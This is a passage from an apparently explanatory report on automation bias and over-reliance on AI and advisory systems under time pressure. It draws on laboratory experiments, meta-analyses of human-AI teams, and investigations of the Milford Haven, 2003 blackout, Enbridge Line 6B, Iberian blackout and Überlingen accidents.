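| Before own answer | No | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
| Before own answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| After own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| After own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

When the advice came first, the clock raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%, yet accuracy fell by only three points. People without advice lost 15 points. A hurried person was therefore much better off with this imperfect AI than without it, while also repeating more of its mistakes. (Some of those matches are coincidence, since people could have reached the same inferior answer by themselves.)

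When people were under time pressure, showing them the advice second rather than first reduced over-reliance but added 14 seconds per puzzle, with no significant difference in accuracy. At that pace, a person would finish roughly 22 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 29. Someone with a long queue of minor decisions would probably prefer to see the advice first, while someone with a single decision to make and a serious accident to avoid might accept the extra 14 seconds.

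A control room can't always hold back a system's advice until the operator has made a judgement. A warning has to come first, because without it the operator may not know there is anything to judge. A designer can still choose the order of the later stages, for example by sounding the alarm at once but holding back the diagnosis until the operator has made their own. The operator then has to fit two rounds of thinking into the available time. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less. If the second round is too short, the operator may not use the advice.

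Swaroop and colleagues also found that people differed in how much they over-relied on the AI, and that their behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the last ten. The less over-reliant half of participants scored higher than both the AI and people without advice, while the other half generally did not beat the AI. This comparison is partly circular, because people who copy fewer wrong answers tend to score higher. However, the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. Standard personality questions did not reliably predict who would over-rely, so an employer would have to watch people use the system to find out.

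An exploratory analysis suggests that the order in which advice appears matters most for people who copy it most often. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these over-reliant participants scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came second.

### Experts and wrong suggestions

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to do part of their usual job, estimating what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later the staff repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, not a simulation, and it made substantial errors on about half of the images.

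The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 560 judgements made with AI, the experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a wrong estimate in 29 of those cases and gave up a right one in the other 38. Those 38 cases, about 7% of the 560 judgements, were split evenly between timed and untimed images, so time pressure did not make them more frequent.

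The countdown made the experts rely on the AI more. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. When they gave up a right answer, their final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more common. The increase in reliance is better supported than the increase in severity, which rests on 19 cases in each condition, with errors that varied so widely that the difference could easily be chance.

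Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 67 changes may have occurred only because experts give slightly different estimates two weeks apart.

Even in this one experiment, whether the AI helped depends on the measure. With the AI's advice, average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts moved their estimates across the threshold to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Errors across the threshold are the ones that can harm a patient, because an expert who overestimates the tumour cells may send off a sample that gives a false negative.

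The count also leaves out cases in which the expert and the AI made the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises an earlier pathology experiment on this "false confirmation", in which an AI's agreement reinforced an expert's wrong estimate. Time pressure weakened the effect in that experiment. Hurry can apparently make people more willing to move towards advice that contradicts them and less influenced by advice that agrees with them. A single figure for "reliance" would combine these two effects.

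### Why the numbers are so far apart

Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong instructions the aid gave them. The pathologists' rate of 7% is a share of all their judgements with AI, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The pathologists may well have been more careful, but because the denominators differ, the two percentages do not measure by how much.

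Using a system more is different from believing it more. In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) studied people who planned military strikes with an automated tool. When time ran short near the end of the mission, they used the tool more often, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly.

Some studies create pressure by stressing people, which is different from leaving them short of time. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, put about half of their 80 participants, nearly all of them active-duty military, through a standard laboratory stress test. Everyone then predicted the next number in a sequence, with advice from one AI that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 60%. The test raised cortisol, a stress hormone, but overall made no significant difference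 to how often people switched to the AI's answer. This suggests that hurried people rely on advice more because they lack the time to check it rather than because they feel stressed. With 80 people, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

People can over-rely on advice even when they have no deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a problem that persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to correct it. The researchers offered half of the workers a small bonus for being among the most accurate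 10%, but this did not meaningfully change their performance.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who had to enter a correction let more wrong figures through. But they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra work made people less willing to object, which lowered both *f* and *c*. Hurry seems to have a similar effect.

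Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, but this probably depends on the system. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so scepticism helped. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same people might do worse than everyone else. Accuracy also depended on skill. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

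### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Most experiments compare people with advice to people without it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether people and AI together also outperform the better of the two alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores).

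People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection shows both outcomes with the same procedure. People alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 69% for people with the AI. People alone were right 81% of the time at classifying pictures of birds, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 90% for people with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, operators whose system is more accurate than they are because the data are too complex for a person may also be poor at telling when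 to trust it.

The comparison is demanding because it selects the better of the two after both have been scored. This slightly favours the winner when the scores are close, and a plant may not know in advance which will be better on a given day. The comparison also averages over mistakes of every size. A combination that is a few points less accurate could still be safer if it avoids the worst errors, but the pooled scores would not show this.

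Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the results, with people checking small samples. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

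More capable AI has not closed the gap, at least in these studies. Neither analysis separates people who were short of time from those who were not, so the evidence on time pressure comes from the handful of individual experiments.

### From students to trained operators

Trained people seem to follow wrong advice less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that much of the evidence for automation bias came from paid online workers with no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker signs of it, or none. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied on the AI less. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups more often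 made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to prevent this.

Experience may not always be enough, as the case of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine suggests. It helps when it lets someone form a strong opinion before the advice arrives, as a pathologist can when looking at a slide. It may help less when the advice is the first sign of trouble.

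The laboratory tasks also differ from control-room work in ways that training would not remove. In most of the tasks, the evidence needed for a check was already on the screen, and a time limit only reduced the time to look at it. An operator who has six minutes instead of twelve may have plenty of time to look at the screen but no longer have enough to send a colleague to the gauge. We can learn little about this from an experiment that cuts an X-ray inspection from 9 seconds to 4.5. Skitka's students also knew that their gauges were always right, which no plant operator can assume.

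The aid in Skitka's experiment also failed far more often than a system in a plant would. It failed 12 times in 67 minutes, and the students still missed many of those failures. An operator whose system last made a serious mistake a year ago has much less reason to be on guard.

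## How have advisory systems failed operators in plants, pipelines and power grids?

Trained operators mostly work with systems that have been right for months. The best evidence on how such systems fail them comes from official accident investigations. The accidents below all involved conventional software, with alarm limits, equations and physical models that engineers wrote, rather than machine learning. Much of the operators' difficulty would carry over to machine learning systems, because a missing alarm or a distrusted one is about as hard to check whether the software uses an equation or a neural network. Investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they can see which signals mattered, but they rarely examine the many shifts on which operators correctly dismissed the same signals.

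### Milford Haven: more alarms than two people could read

On the morning of 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators spent about five hours trying to steady the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. Meanwhile, a control valve on the outlet of a column was shut, but the control system showed it as open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists this fault among the causes. The liquid that operators sent into the column could not leave, so the column filled and the excess went into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas and could not cope with so much liquid. A corroded pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded, but nobody died.

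In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the control system raised 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, and two operators had to read, acknowledge and act on them. In the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues used for their experiments, checking an alarm took about eight seconds. At that pace, the two operators could have checked about 165 of the 275 alarms if they had done nothing else.

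An alarm flood can do harm even if every alarm is true, because each one takes time to read, and that time adds to the noticing time in the earlier inequality. The Milford Haven operators had hours between the storm and the explosion, but by the end they had a few seconds per alarm and no way to tell which alarms mattered.

Comparing the column's inflow with its outflow, a simple check in principle, would have exposed the shut valve. If liquid is flowing in and none is coming out, the column is filling, whatever the valve indicator shows. The flow and level readings did not depend on the faulty valve indication. But HSE found that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overviews of the process, so an operator presumably had to collect the figures from separate displays and do the sum mentally while alarms kept arriving.

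The operators could also have shut the unit down without diagnosing the fault. HSE lists their attempts to keep it running among the causes, along with poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. The accident therefore had other origins, but the flood helps to explain why two operators with hours to act did not stop it.

The investigators recommended displays that give an overview of the process, including a balance of what enters and leaves where useful. They wanted safety-critical alarms to stand out, and no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. They also wrote that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

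### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that had stopped

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, cutting 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, in the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The operators there saw almost nothing wrong on their screens for most of the hour in which they could have prevented it.

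Two advisory systems failed that afternoon in different organisations. One was a state estimator at MISO, the regional body that watched over the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid and its neighbours'. A grid has thousands of meters, and some of their readings are missing, late or wrong. A state estimator combines them with a map of which lines are in service and calculates the voltages across the network that fit the readings best. In the usual method it finds the state *x* that minimises

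*Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²*

Here *zᵢ* is a reading, *hᵢ(x)* is what that meter should read if the grid is in state *x*, and *σᵢ* is the meter's typical error. Once the estimator has a good fit, another program simulates the loss of each line and generator, one at a time, to test whether the grid could survive it.

The estimator's calculation depends on its map of which lines are in service. Suppose three identical lines carry 900 MW between two substations, 300 MW each, with meters on the total and on two of the lines. If the unmetered line trips, the other two carry 450 MW each. An estimator that still has the third line on its map calculates equal flows on all three, so two readings of 450 MW imply a total of 1,350 MW, while the meter on the total reads 900 MW. No set of flows matches all three readings, and the estimator gives a poor solution or none.

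This is roughly what happened at MISO. Shortly after noon, the estimator stopped fitting its readings because a line in Indiana had gone out of service and the map did not show the change. An analyst corrected the map and got a good solution by about 13:00, but had switched off the automatic runs while working on the problem and forgot to switch them back on. A colleague noticed at about 14:40. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped, and the map did not show that change either. The estimator and the simulation program were not fully working again until 16:04.

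FirstEnergy's alarm software failed separately, shortly after 14:14. It was meant to sound an alarm and display a message whenever a line tripped or a voltage left its range, but nothing in the control room showed that it had stopped working. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

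At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line called Harding-Chamberlin sagged into a tree and tripped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports simulations of more than 800 possible failures on the grid as it stood just before then. The grid could have survived any of them, so until 15:05 it was within its limits. Afterwards, two of the failures studied would have overloaded several lines at once. Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes to return the grid to a secure state, but the investigators spent thousands of hours matching their model to the recorded conditions. Operators could not have repeated such an analysis by hand, and without the estimator and the alarms nothing prompted them to try.

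Two more major lines tripped at 15:32 and 15:41. A fourth tripped at 16:06, and the failure spread beyond anyone's control. Operators had about an hour to act after the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line.

### Why the operators discounted the telephone

People outside the control room reported trouble during this time, based on evidence that did not pass through FirstEnergy's computers. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), called because a line between the two networks had tripped and come back. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for it and saw no sign of a problem. AEP later called again. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that the Perry nuclear plant, on Lake Erie, had called at 13:43 and called twice more after 15:30 about voltage swings. On the last call, the plant's operator was unsure how much longer the generator could stay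 connected.

An operator can reasonably discount a single call reporting a line trip when the screen shows no alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a line trips in 10,000 of 10 million short periods and the alarm system misses 100 of those trips. Callers report every real trip, but also wrongly report one in about 10,000 of the other periods. When a caller reports a trip and the screen shows no alarm, the report is then true in only about 100 of 1,100 cases. A second caller with separate evidence makes the report much more likely to be true. If the callers' mistakes are independent, we would expect about 0.1 false pairs of reports over the 10 million periods, compared with 100 true pairs.

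FirstEnergy's operators seem to have judged each call separately against a screen they trusted. Several unrelated callers reported things the screen did not show, which should have made the operators doubt the screen. An operator finally told the computer staff at about 15:42 that nothing seemed to be updating.

That left 24 minutes. The investigators concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have stopped the blackout from spreading. This was more than a fifth of the area's peak load that year. That is a lot to ask of an operator who has just learned that the screens are out of date and has little besides telephone calls to rely on. Yet if harm is proportional to the megawatts lost, the earlier cost rule justifies cutting off 1,500 MW to avoid losing 61,800 MW whenever the chance of a wide blackout exceeds about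 2.4%.

The final blackout report recommended mandatory, enforceable reliability standards (Knowledge Problem, *Final Blackout Report Released Today*), better training and certification for grid operators (ACHR News, 2004), and better real-time tools. An inexpensive way to catch silent failures in an alarm system is to send a regular test signal through the whole system and sound an alert if it fails to arrive.

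### Line 6B: a leak alarm with an innocent explanation

The operators of Enbridge's Line 6B, a 30-inch crude oil pipeline across Michigan, had working alarms, few enough to read, and many hours to check them. They ran the line from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The pipeline broke near the town of Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, and the control centre learned of this more than 17 hours later from a gas utility worker. By then operators had restarted the line twice. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, estimates that 843,444 gallons escaped and that operators pumped 81% of this into the broken line during the restarts.

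Enbridge's leak detection software, the Material Balance System, looked for oil that entered a section of pipe but neither came out the other end nor stayed inside. Meter readings at the two ends can differ without a leak, because oil compresses slightly and pressure changes take time to travel along a pipe. The software therefore fed live pressures, flows, temperatures and densities into a physical model of the line, calculated what the flow in each section should be, and compared this with the meter readings. If the discrepancy exceeded a threshold, an alarm appeared, labelled 5 minutes, 20 minutes or 2 hours, with shorter times indicating larger suspected leaks.

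The model assumed that the pipe was full of liquid. But where the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and forms a bubble, which pipeline staff call column separation. Oil pumped in at one end then fills that space instead of coming out at the other end, so an intact pipe can look like a leaking one. Enbridge's procedure therefore treated the software as unreliable whenever it showed column separation.

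This reasoning was flawed because the analysts dismissed the leak alarm on the basis of a symptom of the leak. A rupture also empties part of the pipe, and the NTSB explains that any void, including one left by a large loss of oil, would produce signs of column separation in the software.

| Time | Event | How the control centre read it |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58–6:03 p.m. | Pressure drops, a pump station shuts itself down, 5-minute leak alarm | Column separation during a planned shutdown |
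| Minutes later | Leak alarm clears | Problem over |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | First restart, repeated leak alarms, almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Pipe refilling |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | Second restart, same result | Severe column separation |
| 10:16 a.m. | Shift lead asks whether to send someone to walk the line | Regional manager sees no need |
| 11:17 a.m. | Gas utility worker reports oil in a creek | Leak; remote valves closed within minutes |

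The first misreading was easier to make because the pipe broke in the last minute of a planned shutdown, when unusual pressures are expected and pump stations stop anyway. The alarm then cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, as it does after any shutdown, whether or not there is a leak. Two operators told the NTSB that once the alarm cleared, they were no longer concerned about the low pressure at Marshall.

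Past experience also suggested column separation. One analyst said that three of every five calls about leak alarms turned out to be column separation, but that figure covered the whole network. On Line 6B, the control centre had attributed only three leak alarms to column separation in the previous year, all of them farther downstream. Column separation usually forms at high points, and the ground around Marshall is nearly flat. Someone who asked how often column separation occurred at this spot, rather than how often it caused an alarm, would have got a very different answer.

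### What the pipeline staff could have checked

The staff did make one good test of their diagnosis. If the pipe only has a gap in it, pumping fills the gap and the pressure rises. During the first restart, a shift lead estimated that this would take about 20 minutes, but that time passed and the pressure had not risen. By about 5 a.m. the operator was pumping 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal in Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. Enbridge's procedure was to treat a shortfall of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

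The shift lead had the line shut down, but nobody concluded that it was leaking. On a conference call at 6:35 a.m., the supervisor considered two explanations, a leak or column separation (a gap in the liquid), and chose to try another restart. Over the two restarts, operators pumped in about 683,000 gallons, enough to fill 3.6 miles of empty 30-inch pipe. A gap that large is implausible in flat country after a ten-hour stop.

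The way people passed on the software's output made matters worse. Under their flowchart, the analysts were supposed to report that the software was showing column separation and was unreliable, and that the operator had to decide whether to start the line. Control centre staff, however, expected each alarm to be either "valid" or "false". When a shift lead asked which this one was, the analyst said it was false, because column separation made the software unreliable. Calling the alarm false implied that there was no leak, when an unreliable alarm leaves that possibility open. The same analyst later told investigators that it was the operator's job to look at the pressures and decide whether there was a leak. Two of the staff on duty said that nobody had trained them to use the leak detection software, and the simulators that operators practised on did not include its leak alarms.

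Several people were suspicious. The operator who carried out both restarts said during the first that the line was either drained or leaking, and after the second that "something about this feels wrong". The operator at the Sarnia terminal suspected a leak and told colleagues in Edmonton. On the next shift, another operator looked back through the recorded data and found the large pressure drop at Marshall from the evening before, which had been available in the data all night.

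Nobody obtained evidence from the ground. When the shift lead finally proposed sending someone to walk the line, the regional manager replied that there had been no phone calls and that "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that". Residents, at least eight in all, had been calling the local emergency number about a smell of gas or oil since 9:25 p.m., but the dispatchers did not connect the smell with Enbridge's pipeline. The manager relied on the absence of warnings, much as FirstEnergy's operators had, without knowing whether a warning would reach the company.

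Visiting the site before restarting the pipeline would have cost little compared with the cleanup, which had reached about $767 million by October 2011. The NTSB puts Enbridge's lost revenue at $13.2 million for an outage that lasted into September, or less than $0.5 million a day. If a day's delay costs $0.5 million and finding the leak before the restarts would have saved even half of the cleanup cost, the delay is worth it whenever the chance of a leak is above about 0.13%. Analysts took between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per shift, so walking the line for every alarm would be impractical, but it would be practical to walk it when the pressure has failed to return.

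Enbridge's rules required operators who could not restore the column within 10 minutes to shut the line down and have field staff check for a leak. On the first restart, operators pumped for 59 minutes, partly because a shift lead was following a draft procedure that started the 10-minute count only after the estimated time needed to fill the column. The National Energy Board, then Canada's pipeline regulator, found that Enbridge repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and did not follow approved procedures.

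The NTSB recommended that Enbridge train its control centre staff as teams and make its leak detection accurate during start-ups, shutdowns and column separation. It also asked the federal regulator to extend its qualification requirements from operators to all control centre staff involved in operating decisions. At the time, nobody had to test the shift leads or analysts, who had done most of the diagnosing.

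### Iberia in 2025: no time for advice

In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, by contrast, the last stage was too fast for any operator to respond. More than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, describes how high voltage set off a chain of disconnections. The first large one, near Granada, came at 12:32:57. Others followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current links to France and Morocco were gone, 24 seconds after the disconnection near Granada.

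Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power is the part of an alternating current that does no useful work but raises the voltage when there is too much of it. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the rest by hand, and had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* dates the final rise in voltage from 12:32:00, so an operator who noticed it instantly would have had 57 seconds to act before the Granada disconnection.

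The answer is less clear if the available time is counted from earlier in the day. ENTSO-E reports the first significant voltage swings from 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, found that voltages at several places in Spain entered the emergency range during the morning and changed too much in response to operators' actions. Shortly after noon the grid began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts. On those two measures the grid was recovering, but its remaining ability to absorb a rise in voltage mattered most.

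If advisory systems were at fault, it was because the operators lacked one they needed. The panel did not list a false display or a wrong recommendation among the causes. According to Power Magazine, it recommended showing reserves of reactive power in real time and developing indicators that detect a weakened grid before anything trips. It also recommended reactors that switch automatically, for the last minute before a collapse. But the existing automatic defence plans worked as designed and still failed to stop the collapse. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and the danger this time was high voltage.

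### Poor advice or poor management?

| Accident | What the system showed | What was true | Available time | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven | Valve open, then 275 alarms in 11 minutes | Valve shut, column filling | About 5 hours | Flows and levels on either side of the valve |
| 2003 blackout | No alarms | Alarm software dead, lines tripping | About 1 hour | Calls from AEP and the Perry plant |
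| Line 6B | Leak alarms with signs of column separation | Pipe broken | 10 hours before the first restart | A person at the site |
| Iberia | Voltage settling | Too little reserve against a rise | About 1 minute at the end | None that anyone could use in time |

More time would have helped in Spain but probably not at Enbridge, where three shifts in a row kept the same diagnosis. More independent evidence would have done little for the operators at Milford Haven, who could not read the evidence they already had. FirstEnergy's operators had both time and evidence but had no reason to doubt their screens until it was nearly too late.

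The investigators put much of the blame on management. The NTSB attributes the rupture and the long release to "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge, and according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine, it called the event an "organizational accident". A 2005 inspection had found the crack that eventually broke the pipe, but the company did not repair it. At FirstEnergy, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the planning studies were not robust, thorough or up to date. In 2003, AEP had shared studies with the company identifying nine pairs of failures that would probably lead to a voltage collapse across north-east Ohio, but the plans that FirstEnergy's operators used included none of this. The operators also had no procedure for losing the Perry plant, although the company had long recognised this as the most serious single failure in the Cleveland area. Oil & Gas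 Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists the official causes as operator error, line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, and does not mention software.

Management is clearly the better explanation of why the pipe cracked and why trees had grown into the power lines, but it explains less of what the operators did next. At Enbridge, one of the operators on duty at the rupture had 29 years of experience and the one who restarted the line had about three and a half, yet both accepted the same wrong diagnosis from the analysts and their software. With a leak detector that still worked during column separation, the same people under the same managers would probably have stopped. They would probably also have stopped with the existing detector if managers had enforced the 10-minute rule. Since either change might have been enough, the accident cannot show which mattered more. Finding out would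 require comparing well-run and badly run control rooms that used the same software, which accident investigators do not do.

The history of the 10-minute rule suggests why the two explanations are hard to separate. Enbridge adopted it after a rupture in Minnesota in 1991, when staff in the same control centre blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into a broken line for more than an hour. The company knew about this mistake for 19 years, which counts heavily against its management. But the rule, as Enbridge described it to the regulator in 1991, required operators to shut down if they could not establish a reason for abnormal conditions within 10 minutes. Under that wording, a wrong diagnosis counted as a reason, so an operator who had one could keep pumping. The later procedure for column separation required a shutdown whatever the operator believed, but the draft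 that the shift lead used in 2010 again allowed operators to keep pumping on a wrong diagnosis.

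## How have they failed operators in aviation, shipping and rail?

Enbridge's staff had all night to reconsider their diagnosis, but pilots and air traffic controllers often have less than a minute. A ship's officers may have a day or more to notice a problem, but they will not look for one if the screen looks normal. The five cases below again involved conventional, rule-based software. In most of them, the software calculated correctly, and the problem was how the advice reached people or how it fitted with what others were doing. Using a machine-learned system would not change that.

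### Überlingen: two instructions that were each right

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance. All 71 people aboard died, 69 of them in the Tupolev. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet under air traffic control from Zurich, and both carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without ground equipment.

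TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, and every second it updates the time left until the closest approach. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the thresholds for high altitude. At 48 seconds TCAS announces "traffic, traffic", which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, if the two would still pass too close, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The Tupolev and the Boeing were 7.11 nautical miles apart at that point and closing at about 710 knots, which left 36 seconds.

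If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its crew got "descend". TCAS assumes that each pilot will start to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. At that rate, each aircraft moves 750 feet in thirty seconds, so two crews who comply should pass about 1,500 feet apart.

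Seven seconds before TCAS issued these instructions, the Zurich controller had begun telling the Tupolev to descend.

| Seconds before collision | Message | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both aircraft | The Tupolev's crew already have the other aircraft's lights in sight |
| 43 | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly | Its pilot starts down as the message ends |
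| 36 | TCAS: "climb" in the Tupolev, "descend" in the Boeing | The Boeing descends, and so does the Tupolev |
| 33 | Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb" | The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | The Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster | The Boeing's crew comply |
| 13 | Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" | The controller does not hear them |
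| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster | The copilot says so, but the descent continues |
| 0 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either instruction alone would have prevented the collision. The aircraft met about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so if either the Tupolev or the Boeing had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. This version of TCAS could reverse its instructions when an aircraft went the wrong way, but here it only strengthened them.

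The Tupolev's crew had no way to check which instruction was right. At night and at that height, they had nothing to compare the other aircraft's lights against, so they could not judge its altitude or path by eye. The controller then told them it was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at ten o'clock.

Two independent advisers can disagree without either having made a mistake, though an operator would normally assume that one had. This happened at Überlingen, where the controller and TCAS each lacked the other's information. TCAS could have reported its instructions to the ground automatically, but nobody had yet activated the data link. The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision, by which time he had turned to another aircraft.

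### The warning that Zurich had lost

The controller had acted late, largely because of conditions in his control room. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations to bring a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen. He kept trying to phone that airport, but technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines for maintenance, and the backup had a fault.

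The same maintenance disabled the visual half of the centre's own collision warning, the short-term conflict alert. The visual warning normally appeared on the radar screen 120 seconds before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, and a separate alarm sounded once they had done so. The BFU's distances imply that the visual warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. To keep the aircraft properly separated with an ordinary instruction, the controller had to give it at least 103 seconds before the collision, so he would have had about 50 seconds to notice the warning and speak.

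The audible alarm still worked and sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. Hearing it might not have helped, since the controller believed he had already resolved the conflict.

A memorandum had told the controllers that the radar would run in a "fallback" mode, but it did not state that this mode had no visual alert. The controller on duty said he had not known of the written instructions. The absence of alerts on his screen may therefore have reassured him, as the silent alarms reassured FirstEnergy's operators. Controllers at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, where the alert was working, saw the danger 128 seconds before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich.

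### Which instruction takes priority

In 2002 the Tupolev's crew could have found support in the rules for following either TCAS or the controller. Their flight manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS instructions as recommendations, but also prohibited manoeuvring against them. International procedures warned against opposing TCAS while leaving pilots "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. European guidance from 1998, however, said that pilots should follow TCAS if the controller contradicted it. The BFU listed these inconsistencies among the causes of the accident.

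Under today's rule, pilots follow the TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with the controller's. According to Code7700, a reference site for pilots, American-trained crews already did this, and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, now agrees.

Giving TCAS priority over controllers works because both crews know in advance which instruction to follow, so neither needs time to check and each can predict what the other will do. This doesn't depend on TCAS being right more often than controllers. The BFU argues that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply, and that a crew who stop to check with the controller may run out of time for the manoeuvre. However, crews will also follow TCAS on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

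Crews have not always followed the rule, even after it was written down. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had started to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to the Swiss investigators' findings, which Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

### Royal Majesty: a position that still looked right

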